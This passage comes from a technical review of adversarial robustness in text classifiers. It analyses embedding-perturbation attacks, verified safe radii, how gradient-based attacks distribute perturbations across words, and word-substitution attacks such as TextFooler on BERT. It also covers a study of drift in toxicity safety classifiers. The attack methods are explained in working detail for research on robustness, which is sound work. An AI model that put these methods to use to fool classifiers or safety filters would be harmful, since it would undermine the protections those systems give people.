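| 25 | 75.7% | 0.116 | 0.023 | 78.0% | 1.234 |
| 50 | 81.1% | 0.029 | 0.004 | 78.0% | 0.394 |
| 100 | 81.8% | 0.023 | 0.002 | 77.8% | 0.310 |

Part of the fall on SST comes from dividing by the diameter, which grows from 2.24 to 10 between the first row and the last. This growth alone would reduce the divided bound by a factor of 4.5. Without the division, the SST bound still falls by a factor of about 27. The undivided IMDB bound first rises and then falls, ending at less than a quarter of its first value.

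The comparison also has to account for accuracy, because a classifier that gave every text the same label would have an unlimited safe radius but be useless. On AG News, a four-class task, the classifier with 5 numbers per embedding had a bound of 0.072 but was right only 41% of the time. With 100 numbers, the bound was 0.011 and accuracy was 78%. Short embeddings may seem more robust on AG News partly because the classifier has learned little from the words. This can't explain the IMDB results, where accuracy hardly changed.

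The verification may also get looser as the embeddings get longer, in which case the lower bound would fall faster than the safe radius itself. An attack could settle this. La Malfa and colleagues write that their tree search confirms the trend, but they report search results for two lengths of the same embedding only on NEWS, a dataset of short news texts in seven classes. The search found a successful one-word replacement in 96.5% of texts with GloVe embeddings of 50 numbers and in 89.7% with embeddings of 100, which is slight evidence against the trend.

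Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, tested much longer embeddings, from 100 to 1,100 numbers, in LSTM sentiment classifiers. They used a substitution attack that deletes each word in turn to find the most important ones, then replaces them with synonyms until the label changes. Longer embeddings did not make the classifiers more vulnerable to this attack. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was between 22% and 33%, with no trend across the ten lengths. On Twitter messages, it rose from 56% at 100 numbers to about 65% at 1,100, while accuracy on unaltered messages rose only from 78.6% to 79.8%.

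The two studies are compatible. The substitution attack takes its synonyms from a separate set of word vectors and sets no limit on how far a word can move in the classifier's embedding space, so a smaller safe radius doesn't necessarily help it. The studies also overlap only at 100 dimensions, where the first stops and the second starts. Together they suggest that very short embeddings can give large safe radii, and that adding dimensions beyond the first hundred does little to help an attacker who can only change words.

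Chattopadhyay and colleagues emphasise a different finding, that altered texts mainly fool the classifier they were made for. Reviews altered to fool the IMDB classifier with 1,000 numbers per embedding cut its accuracy to 22%, while the other nine classifiers still labelled between 69% and 78% of them correctly. They attribute this to the difference in embedding length. The classifier with 950 numbers was the most affected of the nine, at 69%, but the one with 1,050 reached 75%, the same as the one with 400. Since there was only one classifier of each length, separate training could explain the result equally well. Comparing two separately trained classifiers with the same embedding length would test this.

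### Embeddings trained for the task

How the embeddings were trained may matter more than how many dimensions they have. GloVe places words that occur in similar contexts close together, which brings "good" near "bad". Training embeddings with a sentiment classifier does not encourage this, and La Malfa and colleagues observe that the resulting embeddings mostly capture whether a word is positive or negative. The table compares the two kinds at 50 dimensions.

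| Dataset | Embedding | Accuracy | Lower bound, one word | Texts with a successful one-word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | trained for the task | 78.0% | 0.394 | 6.0% |
| IMDB | GloVe | 75.8% | 0.133 | 39.7% |
| SST | trained for the task | 81.1% | 0.029 | 52.2% |
| SST | GloVe | 82.4% | 0.053 | 81.1% |
| AG News | trained for the task | 69.2% | 0.015 | 50.0% |
| AG News | GloVe | 89.2% | 0.040 | 22.4% |

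The AG News bounds use the L-infinity norm and the others use L2, so bounds are comparable only within a dataset. On IMDB, the task-trained embeddings have a larger lower bound and fewer successful word replacements than GloVe. On SST, they also have fewer successful replacements, but their lower bound is smaller. The two measures can disagree because the bound covers all directions around a word, whereas a replacement needs an actual word across the decision boundary. On AG News, GloVe does better on both measures, but the task-trained classifier was also 20 percentage points less accurate.

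La Malfa and colleagues also tried counter-fitting, which adjusts existing embeddings to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. For task-trained embeddings on AG News, it raised the lower bound from 0.072 to 0.145 with 5 dimensions and from 0.026 to 0.088 with 10. The gains were smaller for embeddings with more dimensions, and the bound fell from 0.050 to 0.033 for 50-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on Twitter.

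### How far apart are the words?

To judge whether a radius of 0.002 is small, we need to know how far apart the words are. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this for BERT-tiny, a small version of BERT with 128 numbers per embedding. They computed the L-infinity distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary to the nearest other token. The smallest distance was 0.030, and the median was 0.106.

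They then tried to certify that the sentiment labels of 100 SST-2 texts, each eight tokens long, would stay the same when all the token embeddings moved at once. Their method approximates the whole network as linear around each text and adds an allowance for the error. For comparison, they attacked the same texts with random samples and projected gradient descent.

| L-infinity radius | Share of the median distance to the nearest token | Labels certified | Labels no attack changed |
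|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 97% | 98% |
| 0.002 | 1.9% | 95% | 98% |

For these texts, the two bounds are nearly equal, and perturbations of up to 0.002 change very few labels. Even the two closest token embeddings are 15 times that distance apart. This comparison is approximate because the certificates apply to the vectors after the embedding stage, in which BERT adds position information to the token embeddings and rescales the result.

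A certificate at 0.002 covers every combination of changes that moves each of the text's 1,024 numbers by at most 0.002. It applies only to that text and doesn't show that the label is correct, which matters for a classifier with a validation accuracy of 71.1%. It also doesn't cover any word replacement, because every other token lies outside the certified region. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their target as continuous perturbations.

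The certificates are not strict proofs either. Zhang and colleagues call them sound, but estimate the allowance for error from sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor, 1.5 for BERT-tiny. When they used the same factor on GPT-2, a larger language model, an attack changed the output inside two certified regions. A factor of 2.0 removed both failures, and no attack broke any of the BERT-tiny certificates. A fully proven allowance is available, but on a small test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one, and with an allowance that large the method could certify much less.

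Labels start to change well before an embedding reaches another word. Gao and Oates's universal vector changed many of BERT's SST-2 labels at an L2 length of 0.2 per token, although the tokens kept most of their nearest neighbours. A radius of 0.002 in BERT-tiny allows an L2 length of at most 0.023 per token. The two models' embeddings may differ in scale, but the figures are consistent with almost no labels changing at a few per cent of the distance between words, and many changing somewhere between that point and the next word.

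### Noise on a whole-sentence vector

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) appears to report a much more dramatic collapse in safety classifiers, which flag harmful text. Each classifier is a logistic regression that takes a single vector, produced by a language model, for a whole comment. The concern is that the owner might update the language model, which makes the vectors drift, without retraining the classifier. There is no attacker, and the perturbation changes the vector for the whole comment, not the word embeddings.

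They used 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and two language models from the Qwen family. They scaled each comment's vector, which has 896 or 1,024 numbers, to length 1, trained the classifier on 7,000 of the vectors and perturbed those of 2,000 others. They simulated the drift in three ways, each with a strength $\sigma$, and rescaled the result to length 1:

- Gaussian drift adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number.
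- Directional drift adds the same vector of length $\sigma$ to every comment.
- Subspace drift applies a random rotation-like transformation that grows with $\sigma$.

Sahoo and colleagues mainly measure ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. ROC-AUC started between 0.85 and 0.90, fell by less than 5% for $\sigma$ below 0.01, and was close to 0.5 for $\sigma$ above 0.02. They describe a $\sigma$ of 0.02 as 2% of the vector's length, or a turn of about 1 degree.

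This description is wrong for Gaussian drift. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ numbers has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. At $\sigma = 0.02$, that is $0.02 \times 29.9 = 0.60$ for 896 numbers and $0.02 \times 32 = 0.64$ for 1,024, or about 60% of the vector's length. Because the noise is nearly orthogonal to the vector, it turns the vector by 31 to 33 degrees. At the largest strength tested, 0.15, the noise is more than four times as long as the vector. Failure under this much noise is not evidence that the classifier is unusually fragile, and it fits the earlier argument that random noise must be long to have much effect in many dimensions.

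Directional drift is small. It adds the same vector, of length 0.02, to every comment's embedding and turns the embedding by about 1 degree. This changes every score of a linear classifier by the same amount, and the rescaling afterwards makes little difference, so the order of the comments should hardly change. ROC-AUC depends only on that order, so it should hardly change either. Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse for all three kinds of drift but don't explain how it arises in this case. Without an explanation, the result is weak evidence that a turn of 1 degree can disable such a classifier.

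They also found that when accuracy had fallen to 51.7%, the classifier's average confidence was still 0.73, compared with 0.85 before the drift, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. This can happen because logistic regression computes confidence from a score's distance from zero, and noise can move scores across zero without reducing their average distance from it. An owner who monitors only average confidence could therefore easily miss the failure.

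## How does an attack divide the perturbation among the words?

An attack with a single L2 budget for the whole text moves each word in proportion to its gradient norm. Other budgets divide the perturbation differently, and some move every word equally far. Which words move most therefore depends partly on the attacker's choice of norm, and they are not necessarily the words that contribute most to the score.

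### One budget for the whole text

The one-step attack adds $r = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$ to the joined embeddings. Let $g_t$ be the part of the gradient that belongs to word $t$. Sato and colleagues write the perturbation for each word separately, and its length follows directly:

$$r_t = \varepsilon \, \frac{g_t}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \|r_t\|_2 = \varepsilon \, \frac{\|g_t\|_2}{\|g\|_2}$$

Suppose the gradient of the loss for the text "acting is good" is (0.3, 0.4) at "acting", (0, 0.1) at "is" and (1.2, 0.5) at "good". The gradient norms are 0.5, 0.1 and 1.3, and the norm of the joined gradient is 1.396. An attack with a budget of 1 then moves the three words by 0.36, 0.07 and 0.93.

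Since $\varepsilon$ and $\|g\|_2$ are the same for every word, ranking the words by perturbation length gives the same order as ranking them by gradient norm. The squared lengths of the words' perturbations add up to $\varepsilon^2$, and "good" accounts for 87% of that total. It also accounts for 87% of the predicted rise in the loss, because word $t$ contributes $g_t \cdot r_t = \varepsilon \|g_t\|_2^2 / \|g\|_2$ to it. Each DeepFool step divides its perturbation in the same way, since it is also a multiple of a joined gradient.

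*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a training method for language models, uses this equivalence to save time. It ranks the words of a text by how far an attack would move them. Since only the order matters, it sorts the words by gradient norm instead of running the attack.

A word whose gradient is zero doesn't move, and sometimes the gradient is zero only because of the implementation. Miyato and colleagues generated perturbations for at most 400 words from each end of a text. In their longest IMDB review, which has 2,506 words, at least 1,706 words in the middle therefore didn't move, regardless of their meaning.

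### Other budgets

In general, the best first-order attack raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient $g$, which is the largest value that $g \cdot r$ can take when $r$ has length 1 in the attacker's chosen norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, a 2018 work on image classifiers, proves this rule. According to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the rule's error is of order $\varepsilon^2$ for L2 and L-infinity budgets. The table applies the rule to "acting is good" with $\varepsilon = 1$ and four kinds of budget.

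| What may not exceed ε | "acting" moves | "is" moves | "good" moves | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the whole perturbation | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| Change in any single number (L-infinity) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.50 |
| L2 norm for each word separately | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Sum of the words' L2 norms | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Budgets under different norms aren't comparable, so only the pattern within each row matters here.

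Under an L-infinity budget, the sign step moves every number with a nonzero gradient by the full $\varepsilon$, however small that gradient is. If a word's embedding has $d$ numbers, all with nonzero gradients, the word moves by an L2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. In the example, "is" moves less only because one of its two gradient entries is zero. After a single step, all the words normally tie, so a list of the most perturbed words is useless.

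When each word has its own L2 budget, the attack also moves every word equally far. The attacker can choose each word's perturbation independently, and the best choice is $\varepsilon \, g_t / \|g_t\|_2$, which has length $\varepsilon$. If the budget applies to tokens instead of words, a word split into four tokens moves twice as far as an unsplit word. The universal vector of Gao and Oates also moves every token equally far, because it is the same for every token.

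Whether the gradient is normalized over the whole text or word by word matters in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019), which computes a perturbation for each word and then keeps only the longest ones. The main formula divides by the norm of the joined gradient of all the words, so the perturbations differ in length and the selection makes sense. But the algorithm, as printed, divides each word's gradient by its own norm, which would make every length equal to $\varepsilon$ and the selection arbitrary. Barham and Feizi presumably meant the whole-text formula, since they say the method perturbs only words that contribute significantly to the probability of the correct label.

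One experiment trained a classifier with only a quarter of the perturbations in each IMDB review kept. Its accuracy was 93.54%, compared with 93.58% when every word was perturbed. This suggests that the many small perturbations add little to training, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The sparse version used a budget of 25 instead of 5 and restricted each word to the direction of one neighbouring word.

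### Why some attacks leave most words alone

In the last row of the table, the attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on the word with the largest gradient norm, because moving the embedding of word $t$ by one unit of distance raises the linearised loss by at most $\|g_t\|_2$.

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, use a penalty based on the same sum. They attack programs that summarise or translate text, which produce a sequence of words instead of a label, but the penalty works in the same way for a classifier. The attacker minimises an attack loss plus

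$$\lambda \sum_t \|r_t\|_2$$

Under this penalty, known as group lasso, moving word $t$ by a distance $x$ gains about $\|g_t\|_2 \, x$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda x$, so the word moves only if its gradient norm exceeds $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, only "good" would move in the example. If the penalty is on the squared length, it is $\lambda x^2$ instead, which is negligible for small $x$. The best distance is then $\|g_t\|_2 / (2\lambda)$, so every word with a nonzero gradient moves.

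The attack takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ and then shortens each word's perturbation by $\eta\lambda$. If a perturbation is shorter than that, it becomes zero. A word can therefore stay in place at one step and begin to move at a later one, once its gradient is large enough.

Cheng and colleagues report that almost all words move under the squared penalty. With group lasso, they changed an average of 2.17 words in news sentences of about 30 words. In 86.0% of cases, the new summary shared no word with the original at the same position. The number of changes is also small because the attack moves each perturbed embedding to the nearest real word after every step, so an embedding that has moved only slightly returns to its original word.

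Restricting the directions in which words can move also changes how the perturbation is divided among them. In the method of Sato and colleagues, each word can move only along lines towards its neighbours, and the budget applies to the weights on these directions. The gradient with respect to a neighbour's weight is the dot product of $g_t$ with the direction towards that neighbour. If a word's gradient is (1, 0) and all its neighbours lie in the directions (0, 1) and (0, −1), the word gets no perturbation, even though its gradient has norm 1.

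### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how fast the score changes as a word's embedding moves. Contribution is how much of the current score is due to the word. The two can differ greatly. When the attack was applied to the averaging classifier, it moved "the" as much as "superb" in "the superb film". But deleting "superb" lowers the average from 0.667 to 0, while deleting "the" raises it to 1. The perturbation sizes therefore don't show that only "superb" is decisive.

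Many networks instead use attention, which gives some words more weight than others. Keep the same embeddings, (2, 2) for "superb" and (0, 0) for the other two words, and the same word scores $s_t = w \cdot v_t$ with $w = (1, 0)$. Now replace the plain average by a weighted one:

$$f = \sum_t a_t s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{u \cdot v_t}}{\sum_k e^{u \cdot v_k}}, \qquad u = (0, 1)$$

The values of $u \cdot v_t$ are 0, 2 and 0, so "superb" gets a weight of 0.787 and each of the others gets 0.107. The total score is $0.787 \times 2 = 1.574$.

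Moving an embedding now has two effects. It changes the word's own score, and it changes how the classifier divides the weight among the words. The gradient has a term for each:

$$g_t = a_t w + a_t (s_t - f) u$$

The term with $u$ is positive for a word that scores above the total, because giving that word more weight would raise the total. The term is negative for a word that scores below the total.

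| Word | Weight | Gradient | Gradient norm | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.107 | (0.107, −0.168) | 0.20 | 5% |
| superb | 0.787 | (0.787, 0.335) | 0.86 | 90% |
| film | 0.107 | (0.107, −0.168) | 0.20 | 5% |

An attack with an L2 budget of 1 moves "superb" by 0.95 and each of the other two words by 0.22. It lowers both the score and the weight of "superb". The other two words get slightly negative scores and more weight, so they start to count against the positive label. The total falls to 0.726, close to the linear prediction of 0.674.

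The words and their scores are the same as in the averaging classifier, so changing only how the model combines them is enough to concentrate the perturbation on the decisive word. Concentration therefore comes from how a model weights and combines words, and having one word carry the opinion isn't sufficient to cause it.

Attention can also concentrate the perturbation on the wrong word. If the embeddings are instead (2, 0) for "superb" and (0, 2) for "film", the classifier gives "film" a weight of 0.787, although its score is zero. "Superb" is still the only word that contributes to the score, and deleting it would still reduce the score to zero. But the gradient norm is 0.80 at "film" and only 0.22 at "superb", so "film" takes about 92% of the perturbation's squared length. Deleting "film" would raise the score from 0.213 to 1.

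This creates a problem for how Wang and colleagues interpret their ranking in InfoBERT. They treat the words with the largest gradient norms as non-robust, meaning that the model should rely on them less, and those with the smallest as not useful. They suggest keeping the words between about the 50th and 80th percentiles. In the attention example, "superb" has the largest gradient norm, so this rule would count it as non-robust even though the label properly depends on it. A word can have a large gradient norm whether or not the model should rely on it. The rule may still help training on average, but the ranking alone doesn't justify it.

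### Saturation and repeated steps

A decisive word can have a very small gradient if its effect on the score has levelled off. This is called saturation. Many networks contain functions that can cause it, such as tanh, which is steep near zero and almost flat for large positive or negative inputs.

For example, a classifier might apply tanh to each word's score before adding the results. In the review "superb value", "superb" might have a score of 3 and "value" a score of 0.5.

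| Word | Score | Contribution, tanh of the score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 3 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| value | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.786 |

"Superb" contributes more than twice as much as "value", but its slope is about 80 times smaller. If each score changes by 1 when its embedding moves by 1 in the steepest direction, a one-step attack moves "value" about 80 times as far as "superb". With a budget of 2.5, the attack lowers the score of "value" to −2.0. The total is still 0.03 above zero, so the label doesn't change.

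Repeated steps can correct this. With the same budget and steps of 0.25, projected gradient descent also starts by moving "value" almost alone. After about ten steps it has used the budget, and the effect of "value" has levelled off in the other direction. The slope at "superb" now matters more, and each projection shifts a little of the budget towards it. The label changes after roughly 45 more steps, when "superb" has moved by about 1.5 and "value" by about 2.0. If the attack continues until the score stops falling, "superb" ends up moving slightly further than "value", by 1.82 compared with 1.71.

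The ranking after many steps therefore differs from the ranking by the first gradient. An attack that stopped after 15 steps, the number that Li and colleagues used on BERT, would still put "value" far ahead. Anyone who reports a ranking from a repeated attack should also give the attack's budget, number of steps and stopping rule.

Another kind of saturation leaves the ranking of the words unchanged because it scales every word's gradient by the same factor. When a two-class classifier has a margin of 10, its probability for the correct label is 0.99995, and the gradient of the loss is only about 0.00005 times the gradient of the margin. Dividing by the norm of the joined gradient cancels this factor, so saturation can hide a decisive word only if it affects some words more than others.

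*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a system for detecting and repairing altered texts, uses several measures of word importance, partly to deal with saturation. One of them, the integrated gradient, moves a word's embedding in a straight line from zero to its actual value and adds up the gradient along the way. When this is done for one word at a time, the dot product of the sum with the embedding equals the word's contribution, which is the difference between the classifier's output with the word and its output with a zero vector in its place. In the "superb value" example, if a zero vector gives a score of 0, the method recovers contributions of 0.995 and 0.462, in the correct order.

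### From saliency to perturbation size

Saliency is a measure from research on explaining neural networks. In its simplest form, it is the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to a word's embedding. Shen and colleagues argue that attacks perturb the most salient words most. With $F_j$ for the probability of the predicted class $j$ and $L$ for the attacker's loss, which falls as the prediction approaches a chosen wrong class, their derivation has three steps:

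1. The attacker lowers the loss by moving each embedding $v_t$ to $v_t - \alpha \, \partial L / \partial v_t$, where $\alpha$ is the step length.
2. By the chain rule, $\partial L / \partial v_t = (\partial L / \partial F_j)(\partial F_j / \partial v_t)$. The second factor is the word's saliency.
3. The first factor is the same for all words, so the distance each word moves is proportional to the size of its saliency.

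In a plain gradient step, words with larger saliency move farther. The same is true of a step with one L2 budget for the whole text, since this scales every word's movement by the same factor. In a sign step, or when each word has its own budget, the size of the saliency has no effect on how far a word moves.

The chain rule in step 2 also requires the loss to depend on the classifier's output only through $F_j$. With two classes it does, because the probability of the wrong class is $1 - F_j$. With more classes, an attack towards a particular wrong class usually follows the gradient of that class's probability. In a news item, the words that most affect the probability of business may differ from those that most affect the probability of technology.

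A larger gap is that Shen and colleagues treat embeddings as continuous to simplify the derivation, while the attacks TextShield is meant to detect replace words and so need suitable replacements. A very salient word with no close synonym may stay unchanged while the attack replaces a less salient one. TextShield also computes saliency on the altered text, whereas the derivation uses the gradient at the original text, and the replacement can change that gradient considerably. The derivation gives a reason to try saliency as a signal, but whether it works has to be tested.

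TextShield reduces the plain gradient to a single number by averaging its entries instead of taking their norm, so positive and negative entries can cancel. For example, a gradient of (0.5, −0.5) has a norm of 0.71 but an average of zero. In the attention example, "superb" has 4.3 times the gradient norm of "the", but about 18 times the average in absolute value. Two studies that both rank words "by gradient" can therefore get different rankings from the same classifier.

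### Budgets for individual tokens

Li and Qiu (2021) object in *TAVAT* that a single budget for a whole text ignores the different roles of its tokens. Their method, token-aware virtual adversarial training, is meant to let tokens with larger gradients move further and to restrict the others more. But the one-step formula already moves each token in proportion to its gradient norm, so a whole-text budget accounts for differences between tokens more than this objection suggests.

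TAVAT also reuses perturbations. Other methods often start from fresh random noise for each batch of training texts, but a token may need a similar perturbation in many texts. TAVAT therefore stores one vector for every token in the vocabulary. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Look up the stored vector $\eta_i$ for each token in the text. Also start an ordinary random perturbation $\delta$ for the whole text.
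2. Add both to the embeddings and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Add a step of length $\alpha$ to each $\eta_i$ in the direction of that token's gradient.
4. Multiply each result by $n_i = \|\eta_i\| / \max_j \|\eta_j\|$, which is 1 for the token with the longest perturbation and less than 1 for the others.
5. If all the token perturbations together exceed the budget, shorten them by a common factor. Update $\delta$ in the usual way, with its own budget of the same size.
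6. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then store the final $\eta_i$ for later batches.

The total perturbation can be up to twice the stated budget, because $\delta$ and the token perturbations each have a budget of their own.

This procedure doesn't quite do what Li and Qiu describe. Step 3 divides each token's gradient by its own norm, so every token's step has the same length regardless of the size of its gradient. The factor in step 4 uses the lengths of the perturbations, not of the gradients. As printed, the rule for the token perturbations therefore uses only the direction of each gradient.

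Small differences in length can also grow quickly. Suppose two tokens have perturbations of length 0.2 and 0.1, the step length is 0.1, and each gradient keeps pointing the same way as the perturbation. After one update, the lengths are 0.3 and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. After two they are 0.4 and 0.067, and after three they are 0.5 and 0.028. The ratio has risen from 2 to 18, and it would have risen just as much if the second token had the larger gradient throughout. Shortening both perturbations by a common factor to meet the budget wouldn't change the ratio at that point.

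TAVAT fills the table with random vectors of the same kind, so their initial lengths are almost equal. The lengths then diverge mainly because some tokens' gradients point in a similar direction from one text to the next, while others change direction and partly cancel the stored vector. A long stored perturbation therefore probably indicates a consistent gradient direction more than high sensitivity.

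Li and Qiu's equation for the update also differs from their algorithm, because it divides the old perturbation as well as the new step by the gradient norm. A token with a gradient norm of 0.01 would have its old perturbation multiplied by 100 before the scaling in step 4, which would favour the least sensitive tokens. The steps above follow the algorithm, which is more plausible.

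## Are the most perturbed words the decisive ones?

Under one L2 budget for the whole text, an attack moves the words with the largest gradient norms furthest. These may also be the words whose removal lowers the score most, but they don't have to be. Comparing the two rankings directly would require attacking many texts, recording how far each word's embedding moved, and then deleting the same words one at a time. The experiments below test only parts of this comparison, and they measure a word's importance in several ways.

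### Four measures of decisiveness

We write $m$ for the margin of the predicted class, $v_t$ for the embedding of word $t$, and $g_t$ for the gradient of $m$ with respect to $v_t$.

- The score drop is how far $m$ falls after deleting the word or replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word.
- The gradient norm, $\|g_t\|_2$, is how fast $m$ can change as the word's embedding moves.
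- Gradient times embedding, $g_t \cdot v_t$, estimates how far $m$ would fall if a zero vector took the word's place. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero.
- The smallest single-word perturbation is the safe radius when only that word may move. A smaller value means a more sensitive word.

The score drop is closest to the definition of a decisive word, but it requires one run of the classifier for every word. A single backward pass gives both gradient measures for all words. The smallest perturbation requires a search or a verification method for each word. Deletion and masking can give different results, because deleting a word moves all later words up one position, while a mask keeps their positions but has its own embedding.

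In a classifier that adds up linear word scores, the drop in score from deleting a word equals the gradient times the word's embedding. The other two measures, gradient norm and safe radius, are the same for every word. In a nonlinear classifier, all four measures can differ.

### A sentence with negation

Suppose a small classifier labels "The film is not good" as negative. Each embedding has two numbers, one for how positive the word is and one for how strongly it negates. "Good" has the embedding (3, 0), "not" has (0, 4), and the other three words have (0, 0). The classifier adds up the first numbers to get $P$ and takes the largest of the second numbers as $N$. The margin of the negative label is

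$$m = P \tanh(N - 2)$$

Here $P = 3$ and $N = 4$, so the margin is 2.89. Without "not", $N$ is 0 and the margin is −2.89, so the classifier correctly labels "The film is good" as positive.

| Word | Score drop on deletion | Gradient norm | Gradient times embedding | Smallest perturbation to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 5.78 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| good | 2.89 | 0.96 | 2.89 | 3.0 |
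| the, film, is (each) | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 3.0 |

Deletion ranks "not" first, but gradient times embedding ranks "good" first. The tanh function is almost flat at $N = 4$, so the gradient gives little sign that removing "not" would reverse the label. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.85, but the actual drop is 5.78.

The gradient norms are nearly equal because changing the first number in any word's embedding, even that of "the", changes $P$. In the first step of an attack with a whole-text L2 budget, "not" would therefore account for about 21% of the squared length and each of the other words for about 20%. The smallest perturbation does single out "not", since moving its embedding by 2 brings $N$ to the point where the margin is zero, but it does not distinguish "good" from "film".

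For a reader, both "not" and "good" are decisive. Only deletion and gradient times embedding rank these two words above the other three.

### Perturbations that point towards real words

A perturbation is a list of numbers, so it isn't obvious what it does to a word. Sato and colleagues made their perturbations readable by allowing only directions that lead to other words. For a word with embedding $v$, their method works as follows:

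1. Find the ten words with the nearest embeddings. For each neighbour $k$ with embedding $v_k$, compute the direction $d_k = (v_k - v) / \|v_k - v\|_2$, which has length 1.
2. Write the word's perturbation as a weighted sum of these directions, $r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $\alpha_k$ of all the words in the text, and scale it to the budget.
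4. Read off the neighbour with the largest weight. Moving towards that neighbour raises the loss fastest.

An unrestricted perturbation has no such weights, so for comparison, Sato and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its direction and the direction to each word in the vocabulary, then chose the word with the highest similarity.

In a positive review, the restricted method's strongest direction for "better" led to "worse", as one would expect if the attack acted on the words that carry the opinion. The unrestricted attack gave a much stranger result for the same review, with its perturbation of the end-of-text marker pointing most nearly towards "Analyze". In a second task, finding grammatical errors, the restricted method moved the wrongly used word "practise" towards the correct "play", while the unrestricted perturbation pointed towards the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY".

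Sato and colleagues explain that the unrestricted attack's perturbations barely matched the direction to any word. The odd words therefore don't show that the perturbations were aimed at them. The sentiment classifier uses 256-dimensional embeddings, and the cosine between two unrelated directions in that space is typically about 1/16. Even the best match in a large vocabulary can therefore be poor, and knowing which word it is tells us little about the perturbation.

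The change from "better" to "worse" also depends partly on the embeddings. The restricted method can choose only among a word's neighbours, and language-model pretraining tends to put opposites close together, as it did with "good" and "bad". With embeddings that keep opposites apart, "worse" might not have been among the ten candidates.

Sato and colleagues then altered texts by finding the word with the largest perturbation and replacing it with the neighbour the perturbation pointed to. In two examples, this switched the classifier's label, though no reader would change it. A negative review that calls its subject a "sorry movie" and complains that it "stinks to heaven" was labelled positive after "this sorry movie" became "that sorry movie". A positive review was labelled negative after "of" became "from" and "this" became "THIS".

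These examples support opposite answers. In one, the attack changes an opinion word, and in the others it changes words that matter only to the classifier. Sato and colleagues call the altered texts typical but don't count how often the largest perturbation falls on an opinion word. They also don't give the margins of these reviews, and almost any replacement might change the predicted label of a review close to the decision boundary.

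### Ranking words by safe radius

La Malfa and colleagues also measure embedding perturbations directly. They use their lower bound on a word's safe radius to measure its importance, treating words with small bounds as important. They compare the results with those of LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one text and uses that model to score each word's importance. Unlike a linear model, the safe radius can account for curved decision boundaries, but it takes more computation.

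The comparison uses two texts. In a positive IMDB review, the bound marked "many" as important and LIME did not. To check this, La Malfa and colleagues searched for replacements and found that changing "many" to "worst" made the label negative. But "worst" is such a negative word that it might have had the same effect elsewhere in the review. Replacing each other word with "worst" would show whether the position of "many" was special. In the other text, a news item about health, a colon had a small bound, but LIME gave it no importance.

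Ranking words by a lower bound can also mislead, because a small bound can mean either that the word is sensitive or that the verification was imprecise. La Malfa and colleagues found that early words have smaller bounds than later ones in LSTMs, while position makes little difference in convolutional networks. They conclude that LSTMs are less robust to changes at the start of a text, since an early word influences every later step. But verification error can also grow at each of those steps, which could by itself make the bounds for early words smaller. Attacking each position would help to separate the two explanations.

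In their search for replacements on AG News, the result depended heavily on the text as a whole. For a technology item that the classifier labelled with a confidence of 0.53, the search found a label-changing replacement for 47 of the 48 words. For another technology item, labelled with a confidence of 0.86, it found no such replacement for any of the 42 words. For a sports item labelled with a confidence of 0.75, it found replacements for three of the 33 words. One of the three was "championship", and replacing it with "wrestling" changed the label to world news.

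The size of the score drop when a word is replaced is a more useful test of decisiveness than whether the label changes. Near the decision boundary, replacing almost any word can change the label. Far from the boundary, no single replacement may be enough to change it, although some words still matter more than others.

### Choosing words by score drop

The remaining experiments replace or mask words and don't measure how an embedding attack distributes its perturbation. They can show which words matter for the label, but they provide only indirect evidence about embedding perturbations.

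*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a substitution attack that first ranks words by how far deleting each one lowers the score of the correct class. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the attack adds the rise in the new class's score. For example, if deleting a word lowers the positive score from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises the negative score from 0.1 to 0.6, the word's importance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The attack then works down the ranking, replacing words with synonyms until the predicted label changes.

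To test whether the ranking matters, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words. They kept the method for finding synonyms and the share of changed words the same. They ran this comparison on BERT, using MR (single sentences from film reviews), AG News, and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Words changed | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy with ranked words | Accuracy with random words |
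|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG News | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

Jin and colleagues say that accuracy rises by more than 45% with random words, and their figures show gaps of 55 to 68 percentage points. A minority of the words evidently influences the label much more than the rest, and deletion is a good way to find them.

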